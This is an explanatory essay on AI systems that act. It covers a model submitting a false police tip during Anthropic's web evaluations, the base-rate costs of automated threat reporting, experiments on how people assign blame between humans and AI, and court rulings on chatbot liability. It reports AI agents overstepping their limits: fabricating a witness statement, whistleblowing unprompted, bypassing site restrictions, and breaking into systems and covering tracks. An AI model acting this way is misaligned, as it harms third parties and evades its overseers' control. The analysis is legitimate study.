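On 18 July 2026 an AI system made the opposite mistake and submitted a police tip when it had nothing to report. Anthropic had asked its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which was on the Philadelphia police's site for unsolved murders. The model submitted the page's form, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description near the street named there. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached the police.

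The model failed to stop before submitting the form. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. Whether a made-up witness statement counts as "destructive" depends on what the rule covers, but a new office worker practising on web forms would probably see that they shouldn't submit this one, whatever the list said.

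Anthropic had failed to make that rule explicit and had let a model practise on live websites. It took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to tell the police, who called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that this and similar cases had minimal real-world effects. The limited effect in Philadelphia was partly luck, because Anthropic had no control over the spam folder.

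Anthropic says it is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that it has also cut off live web access for internal evaluations. Cutting off access is more dependable than changing the training, because a model that can't reach a police website can't send it a false tip, even if it badly misinterprets its instructions.

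The incident shows that a model with access to a police form can write a plausible report about something that never happened, and that its makers may not find out for weeks. Any model given a way to report real dangers could also make false reports like this one. The incident isn't evidence of how well models recognise real threats, because the model wasn't trying to solve a murder.

### What false alarms cost

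Even a system that is usually right would report many innocent people. Suppose an AI system monitors one million conversations, ten of which contain a real threat, and reports everyone it flags to the police. It detects 90 per cent of the real threats and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the innocent conversations.

| | Reported | Not reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 9 | 1 | 10 |
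| Innocent conversations | about 1,000 | about 998,990 | 999,990 |

The system catches nine threats and reports about 1,000 innocent people. The chance that a given report concerns a real threat is

$$\frac{9}{9+1{,}000}\approx 0.9\%$$

or about one in 112. The problem is that threats are so rare. If engineers made the system ten times better at recognising innocent conversations, it would still report about 100 innocent people to catch nine threats. For half of its reports to be right, it could make only one mistake in roughly 111,000 innocent conversations.

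ChatGPT has more than 900 million users a week, according to OpenAI. If each had one conversation a week, and the same rates applied, the system would catch 8,100 threats, miss 900 and report about 900,000 innocent people every week. The true rates may be very different, but no police force could usefully follow up close to that many reports.

With these figures, flagging is worthwhile only if catching one threat does at least 111 times as much good as one false alarm does harm, and that depends on what happens after a flag. A chatbot that responds by showing a helpline number easily meets this condition, because anyone who doesn't need the number can ignore it. A police visit can frighten a family, lead to someone losing their job or end in violence. Many people would still accept 111 such visits to prevent a murder, but catching a threat doesn't always prevent a murder. If one real threat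 in ten would have led to an attack, and the police could stop half of those attacks, the system would report more than 2,000 innocent people for each attack it prevented.

Human review improves the figures a great deal. Suppose reviewers read all 1,009 flagged conversations, recognise 90 per cent of the real threats and wrongly pass on 1 per cent of the innocent conversations. The police would then hear about eight real threats and ten innocent people, but the reviewers would miss roughly one more threat. At ten minutes a conversation, reviewing ChatGPT's weekly total would take nearly 3,800 people working full time. The assumed accuracy is also optimistic, because a tired reviewer may misjudge the same conversations as the software, such as a realistic scene from a crime novel.

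This calculation is a strong argument against automatic reporting, but a poor defence of OpenAI's decision about the Tumbler Ridge account. That account had already passed through the software and reached human reviewers, so the chance that it was dangerous was presumably much higher than one in 112.

A company also cannot object to reporting solely because it would have to make many reports. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation cases in the first half of 2026. But many of those reports concern content that a reviewer can look at, while a report about planned violence is a prediction about what somebody will do.

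### A duty to intervene

The case for a duty to intervene starts from easy rescues. If you could save a drowning child by shouting to the lifeguard, you ought to shout, even if nobody hired you to watch the pool. Similarly, a user may tell only a chatbot about a harmful plan, and the chatbot can write a warning with almost no effort.

Companies also invite people to confide in chatbots, and some already search the conversations for signs of danger. A company that does this gives the public a reason to rely on it. But if the duty applied only to companies that search, a company could avoid it by not searching. The duty would have to include making reasonable checks, which means more surveillance of people who have done nothing wrong.

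An essay on surveillance from O'Reilly, a technology publisher, warns that false alarms would criminalise people for being curious. Reporting might also drive away the people it aims to find. A man frightened by his own violent thoughts might stop talking about them, and a man who intended violence could switch to a model on his own computer, where no company would see what he typed. The system would then catch fewer than nine of the ten threats, while novelists would still set off false alarms.

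Users may also deceive the system. In 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 model sometimes acted as a whistleblower when told to take initiative. Anthropic warned that year, in a passage that BGR quotes, that agents might act wrongly on "incomplete or misleading information". For example, someone in a bitter divorce could show an agent forged emails to get it to report their former partner.

These objections are strongest when a system contacts outsiders by itself, and they hardly apply when a chatbot refuses to help with an attack or urges a suicidal user to call someone. So it makes sense to require more certainty for more serious interventions. The model can respond in the conversation on slight evidence, software can pass stronger cases to trained reviewers, and the reviewers can call the police about the few that seem credible. This is roughly what OpenAI says it now does, although its published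 policy still uses the word "imminent" to describe the risk.

An AI system can't bear a duty to intervene in the way a lifeguard does, because it can't promise to keep watch and has nothing of its own to compensate anyone with if it fails. The claim that AI systems should intervene is therefore best understood as a demand on the companies that build and run them. For now the demand is mainly moral, since AI Law Wiki's *OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026) describes chatbots as having no clear legal obligation to report planned violence, though it notes legislative proposals to require AI safety reporting.

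The duty shouldn't fall mainly on the reviewers, because a reviewer with ten minutes for each conversation will sometimes be wrong, and the company decides how many reviewers to hire, what rule they follow and whether executives can overrule them. Other organisations may share the duty. A school that buys a chatbot for its pupils may know that a girl is in danger when the developer can't, so the school needs someone to read the alerts and call her parents.

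The company also has duties to the people it reports by mistake. They are entitled to know why the police came to the door, and to have any false record corrected. OpenAI's policy lets users appeal a ban, but it doesn't mention a way to challenge a report to the police.

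## How people share out blame between humans and AI

If an AI system flags an innocent conversation and a company reports it to the police, the family who find officers at their door will probably want to blame someone. They might blame the officers, the company or the AI system. There may be good philosophical reasons not to blame the system, but people sometimes do, and psychologists have run experiments to find out when.

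Most of these experiments use vignettes, which are short invented stories. One group might read about a person making a mistake, and another about an AI system making the same mistake. Everyone then rates how much each party is to blame. If researchers assign the versions at random, a clear difference between the groups' average ratings probably comes from the change in the story.

### Credit and blame for a warning device

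In the main experiment by Longin and colleagues, 746 people read about a driver whose car had an AI warning assistant. The assistant was either active or inactive, and the car either crashed or avoided a crash. Participants then rated, on a scale from −100 to 100, how strongly they agreed that the driver was responsible and, separately, that the assistant was. The table shows how much an active assistant changed the average ratings.

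| Outcome | Driver | AI assistant | Comparison when the assistant was active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | Down 28 points | Up 47 points | Driver 68 points higher |
| Crash averted | Down 43 points | Up 137 points | About equal |

The assistant got much more credit than blame. When it was active, people rated it 86 points more responsible for a lucky escape than for a crash, while the driver's rating hardly changed. Bahrami suggests in *People hold smart AI assistants responsible for outcomes* (LMU Munich, 2023) that people relax their standards when nobody gets hurt. Another reason may be that a warning clearly helped if it prevented a crash, but need not have caused a crash that followed it. You would thank your sister for shouting "mind the step" if you caught yourself, but you wouldn't usually blame her if you fell anyway.

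This generosity may not be unique to AI. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* reports that people gave both robots and humans more praise for good results than blame for bad ones after the researchers removed words about the characters' mental states from the stories. When the stories included those words, people held the human more responsible for bad results. A small change in wording can therefore reverse this kind of finding.

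In a second study by Longin and colleagues, 194 people read about a device without AI, and this time there was always a crash. When the device was active, the driver's rating was 17 points lower and the device's 14 points lower. Neither difference was significant in the main statistical analysis, although the margins of error around the raw differences just excluded zero. People called this device a tool, as they had the AI assistant.

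The two studies give good evidence that people hold an AI device more responsible than an ordinary one, because only the AI device's rating rose when it was active. They give weaker evidence that an AI device excuses the driver more than an ordinary one does, because the driver's rating fell by 28 points with the AI device and 17 with the ordinary one, and the margins of error overlap. We also don't know whether people would credit the ordinary device with preventing a crash, though many drivers say that a parking sensor has saved their car from damage.

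### Acting and failing to act

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, asked who is to blame when two drivers share a car. The primary driver steers, and the secondary driver's job is to watch and correct mistakes. Either can be a human or a machine. In one scenario, the primary driver is safely on course when the secondary driver swerves and kills a pedestrian. In the other, the primary driver is heading for a pedestrian and the secondary driver commits an omission by doing nothing.

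The first study had 786 participants, who rated blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100. The two ratings were so similar that Awad and colleagues combined them. These are the averages for the driver who had the last chance to act, with a fully automated car from their second study for comparison:

| Driver with the last chance to act | Swerved into a pedestrian | Failed to swerve away | Difference |
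|---|---|---|---|
| Machine backing up a human | 83.9 | 53.5 | 30.4 |
| Machine backing up a machine | 81.1 | 68.5 | 12.6 |
| Human backing up a machine | 86.9 | 72.7 | 14.2 |
| Human backing up a human | 84.2 | 74.0 | 10.2 |
| Machine driving alone | 80.6 | 75.6 | 5.0 |

People blamed a machine that swerved into a pedestrian nearly as much as a human who did the same. Similarly, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found in *Who's to Blame?* that blame depended on who had broken a norm, not on whether that was a human or a machine.

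The ratings for failing to swerve are lower than those for swerving in every row, and the gap is by far the largest when a machine was backing up a human. The machine's failure to act can't be the whole explanation, since a machine driving alone got almost as much blame for staying on course as for swerving. It got much less blame for staying on course only when a human driver had also made a mistake. A machine acting as the primary driver also got less blame with a human as backup (57.2) than with another machine (67.5). Participants rated the human and machine drivers as about equally competent, so they weren't excusing the machine for being a poor driver.

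The size of this effect is uncertain. The later version of the research, by Awad and Levine (2020), includes five studies. When both drivers had made a mistake, people in the first two studies blamed humans about 17 points more than machines. In the fifth, which had 2,000 participants, the difference was less than 3 points.

Awad and colleagues compare their results with a real crash in May 2016, when a Tesla driver died because neither he nor the car's Autopilot braked for a lorry. A rumour spread in the press that he had been watching a Harry Potter film, though investigators found no evidence of this. One crash can't confirm the experiment's results, but the rumour shows how readily people look for a human fault when a machine has also failed.

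### Choosing a crime and carrying it out

The participants in these car studies knew which driver had made a mistake. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) looked at how blame depends on who decides what to do. In their basic story, a user asks an AI system to make money, and the system chooses to do so by hacking into bank accounts. Fifty people rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 on average, and the user's at 45.

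Carro and Lagnado then wrote a version in which the user orders the hacking and the AI obeys, followed by versions with the roles reversed, so that an AI instructs a human. Each role in the story therefore had a human in it for some participants and an AI for others. The average blame was as follows:

| Role in the story | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the other to hack bank accounts | 86.8 | 57.3 |
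| Hacks the accounts on those orders | 87.1 | 47.5 |
| Asks the other only to make money | 49.7 | 25.9 |
| Chooses hacking as the way to make money | 93.9 | 73.8 |

People blamed a human more than an AI in all four roles. They also treated following orders as a much better excuse for the AI, which they blamed 26 points less when it obeyed an order than when it chose the crime. They blamed a human only 7 points less. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think a human could have refused but an AI system has little freedom to depart from its instructions.

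In another version, the AI also set its own goal, which was to gain more influence over society, and it hacked the accounts to pay for this. People rated its blame at 73.2, almost the same as when the user had asked for money and the AI chose only the method. At least in this story, people's blame depended on who chose the crime and hardly at all on where the ultimate goal came from, although some philosophers think a system must generate its own goals to be an agent at all.

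Carro and Lagnado also added a developer who either ignored the results of safety tests or never ran any. Participants judged the two failings about equally. They blamed the user less when the story included the developer, but blamed the AI about as much as they did without one.

An earlier and much larger experiment seems to show that autonomy matters very little. For *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) recruited 3,315 people in the United States and gave them stories about harm in medicine or war. An AI program, a robot or a human caused the harm, and was either "supervised by a human" or "completely autonomous". On a scale from 0 to 3, people rated the machines' responsibility at 1.48 on average and the humans' at 2.34.

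Lima and colleagues measured the importance of each factor with partial eta squared. This is the variation in ratings that a factor accounts for, divided by the sum of that variation and the variation that nothing in the experiment explains. It was 0.35 for the kind of agent and only 0.01 for autonomy.

These figures don't show that autonomy is unimportant in general. Lima and colleagues varied how they described the agent, whereas Carro and Lagnado varied who made the decision that led to the harm. A supervised trainee surgeon may still choose by herself to cut the wrong artery. Participants may have paid little attention to whether the agent had a supervisor because the same agent caused the harm in both cases. Partial eta squared also depends on how different the versions are, and a human differs from a computer program more than a supervised program differs from an unsupervised one.

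### An AI teammate

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* that working with an AI system can increase the responsibility people assign to a human. In their first study, 302 people imagined processing bank loans with either a colleague or an AI system. An audit then found that their team had discriminated against customers, but did not identify which of the two had made the mistake. Each participant moved a single slider to divide responsibility between themselves and their teammate.

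People with a human colleague assigned themselves an average of 40.8 out of 100 points of responsibility, while those with an AI teammate assigned themselves 47.8. In each of three more studies, which brought the total to 1,801 people, the human's share was 9 to 14 points higher with an AI teammate. The result held for both a filing error and falsified customer records, and when participants judged someone else's team. People in the first study still gave the AI slightly more than half of the responsibility.

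This finding and that of Longin and colleagues, that people held a driver less responsible when an AI assistant was active, can both be true because the experiments make different comparisons. Longin and colleagues compared a driver who had a working AI assistant with one who didn't, while Nyilasy and colleagues replaced a human teammate with an AI. Both patterns would hold if, for example, people held a cook most responsible for a burnt dinner when she worked alone, less responsible when she had a robot helper, and least responsible when she had a human helper.

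The way researchers ask for ratings makes a difference too. On a single slider, any responsibility taken from one teammate has to go to the other. Longin and colleagues used a separate scale for each party, as did Awad and colleagues, whose results we can use to see what a slider might do. When both drivers made a mistake, a human primary driver got 77.7 points with a machine as backup and 73.5 with a human as backup, a difference of only about four points. The backup driver got 53.5 points if it was a machine and 74.0 if it was a human. The primary driver's share of the total was therefore

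$$\frac{77.7}{77.7+53.5}\approx 59\%\ \text{(machine)}\qquad \frac{73.5}{73.5+74.0}\approx 50\%\ \text{(human)}$$

The difference in shares is nine points, close to what Nyilasy and colleagues found, and arises mainly because people blame the machine less. The bank employees in that study may also have a larger share because people hold the AI less responsible, not because they think the employees did anything worse.

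*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 146 studies that compared artificial partners with human partners who performed equally well. On average, people held the artificial partners less responsible. The difference was medium-sized but varied considerably between studies.

Nyilasy and colleagues think the reason is that an AI teammate seems less autonomous. In their second study, participants rated which teammate had more autonomy, and these ratings statistically accounted for about 5 points of a 12-point difference in responsibility. This is weaker evidence than an experiment that varied the AI's autonomy would provide, because participants who had already decided to hold the employee responsible might then have rated the employee as more autonomous. All four studies were about bank loans.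 Nyilasy and colleagues also did not register their plans in advance, so readers can't check whether they chose their analysis after seeing the data.

They also asked how much of a mind the teammate had, for example whether it could tell right from wrong. People saw much less of a mind in the AI, but this did not explain how they divided responsibility. By contrast, Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* found that people blame an AI more when they see it as having a humanlike mind. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* quotes Joo's conclusion that they then blame the humans involved less. Perhaps people blame one AI more than another if its mind seems more humanlike, but when they compare an AI with a human colleague, blame depends more on what each has the authority to do at work.

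### What people respond to

How people assign blame depends most on who did something wrong. In the first study by Awad and Levine, when only one of the two drivers made a mistake, the mistake added about 64 points to that driver's rating, while being human added about 2. Physically causing the harm matters less. When an AI hacked bank accounts on a user's orders, people blamed the user almost twice as much as the AI.

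Labelling a system "AI" can raise or lower the blame it gets. The label makes a device seem more responsible than an ordinary tool, but a teammate seem less responsible than a person. People apparently place AI between the two, so an experiment's result depends on whether the researchers compare AI with a tool or a person. Autonomy matters when the system chose the harmful step, and much less when the system is only described as autonomous. The outcome strongly affects how much credit an AI gets, at least when the AI is a warning device.

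No experiment varied all of these factors together, so we can't rank them precisely. Most participants also lived in a few English-speaking countries, and their answers had no consequences for anyone. A vignette states plainly who did what, which people often dispute in real cases. After the PocketOS deletion, for example, the customer and the cloud provider disagreed in public about whether safer tokens had been available.

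### Whether they blame the right party

People's answers can be inconsistent in ways that give us reason to doubt them. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 people in the United States to act as jurors. Each read two stories, such as one in which a company's AI system leaks an author's unpublished manuscript after an editor uses the system. They divided the fault among the victim, the company that provided the AI, the user and the AI. Of the 190 who passed a reading check on both stories, 36 per cent assigned some fault to the AI at least once.

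The researchers then told everyone that an AI system can't legally be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. One participant's answers about the manuscript show what could happen:

| | Author | Company | Editor | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| If the company took over the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| If everyone's share grew in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
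| Second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The participant had learned nothing new about what the author did, but more than doubled the author's share of the blame and reduced the company's. Participants had blamed the AI in 97 answers, and in 71 of these they moved at least some of its share to the victim or the user. Many of them may have increased everyone's share in proportion. After allowing for that, the researchers still found a shift to the victim or the user in 26 (27 per cent) of the 95 answers where they could make the calculation.

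One of Carro and Lagnado's results is even harder to defend. They retold the story of the user who asks only for money, but described the AI as two parts, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. The user's average blame fell from 49.7 to 28.2. The user had done the same thing in both versions, and participants rated each party separately, so they could blame the extra part without blaming the user less.

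We can criticise these answers without deciding how much blame the author or the user deserves, because their conduct stayed the same. Most disagreements about blame do require that decision. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will go too easy on carmakers, because people blame a machine less when a human has also made a mistake. The ratings show that people do this, but not that it is too lenient. Perhaps 53 points is too low for a machine that should have braked, or 68 is too high for one with no human beside it. To decide, we would need to know what the manufacturer could have foreseen and prevented, and what it owed to pedestrians.

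It isn't always clear what people mean by blame. Awad and colleagues suggest that their participants may have meant only that the machine caused the harm, not that it deserved punishment. Lima and colleagues' participants did want to punish machines to some extent, giving them 1.42 out of 3, compared with 2.41 for humans. Yet they mostly didn't believe that punishment would deter a machine or give it what it deserved, and they opposed letting machines own property, which machines would need in order to pay compensation. Some may have wanted to punish the company behind the machine, or to express anger at what had happened. The average of their answers can't show whether it is appropriate to blame a machine.

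These experiments do not necessarily measure responsibility itself, even if people create responsibility by holding one another to account, as Timaite and Castelle suggest in a similar view of agency. People can make mistakes in a practice that exists only because they take part in it. English speakers collectively determine English grammar, yet any of them may say "between you and I" and correct it when a friend points it out. The jurors who moved blame to the author might also change their minds if someone asked what the author had done to deserve it, but a survey records only the answer they gave at the time.

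The experiments are more useful for predicting who will get the blame, including when that blame is unfair. Joo warns that a humanlike AI could become a scapegoat for the people behind it, which gives a company a reason to make its product seem more human. Nyilasy and colleagues' results suggest a different danger, that a bank clerk will take the blame for a model's mistake about a loan. They recommend that employers make clear who can override the system and record what it recommended. The clerk could then show whether she had any real chance to stop the loan.

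## How the law treats AI systems that act

The customer may want compensation for the model's mistake about a loan, whether or not the bank clerk deserves blame for it. A court has to decide who pays even if philosophers still disagree about responsibility. It usually does so by comparing the AI system with something the law already covers.

### Four models

Suppose a garden centre has a chatbot on its website. A customer asks whether lilies are safe in a house with a cat, and the chatbot wrongly says they are. The cat chews a leaf, and the customer ends up with a large vet's bill. Lawyers could treat the chatbot in four ways:

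| The chatbot is | Who pays | What the customer has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| An instrument of its user | The garden centre | The centre was careless in setting up or checking the chatbot, and this caused her loss |
| A defective product | The chatbot's maker | The chatbot was less safe than people were entitled to expect, and this caused her loss |
| An agent whose principal answers for it | The garden centre | The chatbot was doing the centre's business, and its answer would have been careless if an employee had given it |
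| A legal person | The chatbot | The chatbot broke a duty it owed her |

This picture is simplified, because the rules differ between countries and the customer could sue both the centre and the maker. Still, the choice of legal model can decide the case. If the centre tested the chatbot thoroughly and had no reason to expect this answer, the customer may lose under the first model. She could still win under the third, because a shop has to pay for an assistant's careless advice even if it chose and trained the assistant well. Under the second, she doesn't need to show that anyone was careless, but she has to show what was wrong with a product that its makers may not fully understand.

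Under the first three models, a person or company pays, and the court looks at how carefully the centre behaved, how safe the product was or who the chatbot was acting for. The court doesn't need to decide whether the chatbot is intelligent, so the customer's case would be the same whether the chatbot knew as much as a vet or looked up every answer in a table.

The fourth model would make the chatbot itself liable, as a legal person that can own property, make contracts and be sued. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", but the Commission never proposed such a law. Intelligence isn't necessary for this status either, since New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, also in 2017. The main difficulty is that a chatbot with no assets can't pay a vet, and its maker could use the chatbot's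 separate status to protect the maker's own funds. Parliament could require makers to give each system some money or insurance, but then the makers would still be paying, up to a limit.

### Companies that disown their chatbots

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that passengers could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page of the airline's website said passengers couldn't claim it after travelling, and the airline refused to pay.

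In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held that the airline's chatbot was simply part of its website. The tribunal summarised the airline's defence as a claim that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", words that Schneier (2026) quotes in *AI and Liability*, and found the argument remarkable. It also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's information accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

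This was the first model, because the tribunal found that the airline itself had been careless. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but a German court has since rejected a similar defence. In that case, the chatbot of Aesthetify, a beauty treatment company, described the company's two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. They were doctors but did not hold those titles, as Eckert (2026) explains in *Liability for AI*.

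On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). The law firm Härting explains that the court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct. The order, available from the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, forbids the company from calling the directors specialist surgeons unless they complete the training. The case concerned unfair competition, so the court didn't need to find that a patient had lost money. The ruling isn't final, because the court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

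The courts understandably rejected this defence. If Air Canada had printed the wrong deadline in a leaflet, it could not credibly have blamed the leaflet. Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot composes its answers, but so does a human assistant, and the airline would have been responsible for what the assistant said.

### Google's AI Overviews

Responsibility is less obvious when an AI system summarises other people's websites. In January 2026, Google suggested adding "Betrugsmasche" ("scam") to a search for a German publisher's name. If a user accepted the suggestion, an AI Overview, the summary that Google shows above its search results, described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. The software had mixed up the publisher with unrelated companies, and none of the linked pages connected them.

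The publisher and a related company sued Google in Munich and largely won in a judgment dated 28 May, LG München I (2026). Google argued that search engines have to act only when someone tells them about an obvious violation. German courts allow this because search engines can't check every page on the internet, and people could hardly use the internet without them. The Munich court replied that the overview was Google's own statement, that Google could compare it with the pages it drew on, and that people could search perfectly well without it.

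Google also argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court answered that people remain liable for a false statement even if others could find out that it is false. It added that the overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check them.

The court attributed the overview to Google because Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and only Google could influence its algorithms. That is much less control than Matthias thought responsibility requires. Google didn't have to be able to predict what the software would write, as long as it could change the software or switch it off.

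The judges also held Google liable partly because the publishers might otherwise have had nobody to sue. The linked websites had never made the false claim, and Google would have escaped liability whenever a violation wasn't obvious. This would be a poor reason to blame Google, but German law lets people have an unlawful interference stopped without showing that anyone was at fault. The court ordered Google to stop making the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It didn't award damages, which would normally require intent or negligence.

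Google also relied on freedom of expression. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) quotes the court's reply that an AI's opinion is not "an acquired conviction" but "the result of an algorithm". This counted against Google, because the court gave the opinion less protection than it would have given a person's. The court's reasoning is close to Smith's view that computers calculate without commitment to the world.

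Google won another case in Berlin four days later. A perfume maker complained that AI Overviews used its trademarks when they told people where to buy cheaper "scent twins". Those overviews stayed close to the search results and linked each statement to a source (SKW Schwarz, *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged*, 2026). The Berlin court held that Google was not using the trademarks to advertise anything of its own. The two cases involved different laws, but the law firm SKW Schwarz concludes that a company is more likely to be liable the further an AI's answer goes beyond its sources.

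A company may be worse off legally if its system did something by itself. For example, when one of Google's AI overviews only quotes a newspaper, Google can point to the newspaper, but only Google is left to answer for a new claim the software makes.

The Munich decision may be overturned. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported on 12 June that Google planned to appeal, and no higher court has yet ruled on the case. The outcome matters because the ruling could expose Google to a great many lawsuits. Schneier combines an error rate of about 10 per cent with more than five trillion searches a year to estimate that Google shows 16,000 faulty summaries a second. That estimate is too high because it assumes that every search produces a summary. Most errors also don't harm anyone's reputation, but there would be many lawsuits if even a tiny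 fraction of them led to one.

### Autonomy in legislation

A California law known as AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, rules out one version of Air Canada's defence. Nobody who developed, modified or used an AI system can defend themselves in court by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Competition Policy International's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) lists the law among several ways in which lawmakers and courts keep responsibility with people and companies.

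AB 316 stops companies from arguing that an AI system caused harm by acting on its own, but it doesn't make anyone automatically liable. A company can still argue that its system didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that someone else was partly at fault. A Californian garden centre couldn't defend itself by saying that its chatbot came up with the advice about lilies by itself, but it could say that it had tested the chatbot on hundreds of questions about pets and had no reason to expect a wrong answer. Matthias's argument was largely about foresight, so part of the problem he raised remains.

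The European Union's AI Act uses autonomy to help determine which systems it covers. It defines an AI system partly as one designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". A spreadsheet that only adds up columns falls outside the Act. The Act places duties on the companies that provide and use the systems it covers, however autonomous those systems are. It does little for people who want compensation. The Munich court found that the Act would have given the publishers only a right to complain to a regulator.

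The EU's new Product Liability Directive governs compensation for damage caused by defective products, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The directive also covers systems that change after they leave the factory. Courts deciding whether a product was defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning. The manufacturer of Matthias's lifts couldn't escape liability just by showing that they worked well on the day it delivered them. A court can presume a defect or its effects if the product's complexity makes them excessively difficult for the claimant to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely.

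However, only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses, such as injury, damage to private property and the destruction of data they don't use for work. A late executive couldn't claim for a missed meeting, and PocketOS couldn't have claimed for its deleted bookings. Businesses have to rely on their contracts or on ordinary negligence law. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims about AI easier, but dropped it in 2025.

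### The same result from opposite labels

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026 that people should treat AI agents as tools. If someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, he said, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" (Zweifel-Keegan, *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*).

Schneier says that AI agents "are agents of the person or organization that deploys them". If a company's human agent signs a contract in its name, the company is bound by it, and Schneier thinks the same should apply when the agent is software. Otherwise, companies would have a reason to replace lawyers and doctors with AI systems just to avoid paying for mistakes.

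Despite the different labels, both would hold the company responsible. But calling AI a tool doesn't determine which company should be responsible. In 2024 Ferguson opposed an FTC order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, because Rytr itself had not deceived anyone, even though its customers might use the tool to do so. The FTC cancelled the order in 2025. Ferguson's views in 2024 and 2026 are compatible, since a toolmaker isn't usually liable for what its customers do. But when a customer's AI agent does something that neither the customer nor the maker asked for, calling the agent a tool doesn't settle which of them should pay.

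Calling an AI system an agent doesn't settle how far the company's liability extends. A bakery usually has to pay if its driver scrapes a car on his round, but probably not if he had taken the van to visit his mother in another city. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to compare suppliers' prices, and the agent breaks into a supplier's computer to find them. If courts treated the agent exactly like an employee, the company might argue that it was acting on business of its own, which would be Air Canada's defence in another form. Software has no business of its own, so courts would do better to hold the company liable for whatever the agent does with the access the company gave it.

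A vendor can also be treated as an agent. According to Competition Policy International, a US court let discrimination claims proceed against Workday on the theory that its AI screening tool acted as an agent of the employers who used it. Under that theory, the vendor may be directly liable as well as the employers.

A bill in the US Senate, S. 5051, would give people a right to have AI agents act for them online. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the bill moves toward treating these agents as intermediaries and not merely as automated tools. According to a summary from Senator Warner's office (2026), an agent would have to act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person, which is roughly what people expect of someone who manages their money. But the bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user. If you ask it to find a sofa for under $500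 and it orders two, you might not know whether you have to pay for the second.

### Hacking without a hacker

Companies can often be liable for what an AI system does without anyone asking what the system intended, but the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US hacking law, generally requires that a person intentionally accessed a computer without permission. People who suffer a loss can sue under the Act only if someone violated it, so a lack of intent can defeat a civil suit as well as a prosecution. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the legal scholar Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that civil and criminal hacking laws are not well equipped to cover AI agents.

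The law can already hold people responsible for what their software does, even when it operates autonomously. Robert Morris's worm spread across the internet in 1988. Morris said he hadn't meant to cause damage, but an appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had intended the worm to enter other people's computers without permission, and the law did not require him to intend the damage too.

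The law also works when a company designs an AI agent to enter a particular website. Perplexity's shopping agent logged in to Amazon accounts with their owners' permission. In March 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked the agent because Amazon itself had not agreed to this. Competition Policy International reported in June that the case was before an appeals court. Perplexity may have thought it was allowed to do this, but it clearly intended its agent to enter Amazon.

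Criminal intent is hard to assign when an agent breaks into a system although nobody wanted it to, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The engineers who start a test may intend only to find out what a model can do. The agent may look for a password, try it and cover its tracks, which would be strong evidence of intent in a person. On Dennett's account, we could reasonably say that the agent intended to get in, but the law doesn't treat software as a person who can commit a crime.

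A prosecutor might try to attribute the agent's intent to the company. US courts already do this with employees who commit crimes as part of their work, partly to benefit their employer. To do the same with software, a court would have to decide whether software can intend anything, so the kind of agent matters here. A judge could convict the company on the view that intentions are just a useful way to predict behaviour, but would have to acquit it on the view that they require a mind.

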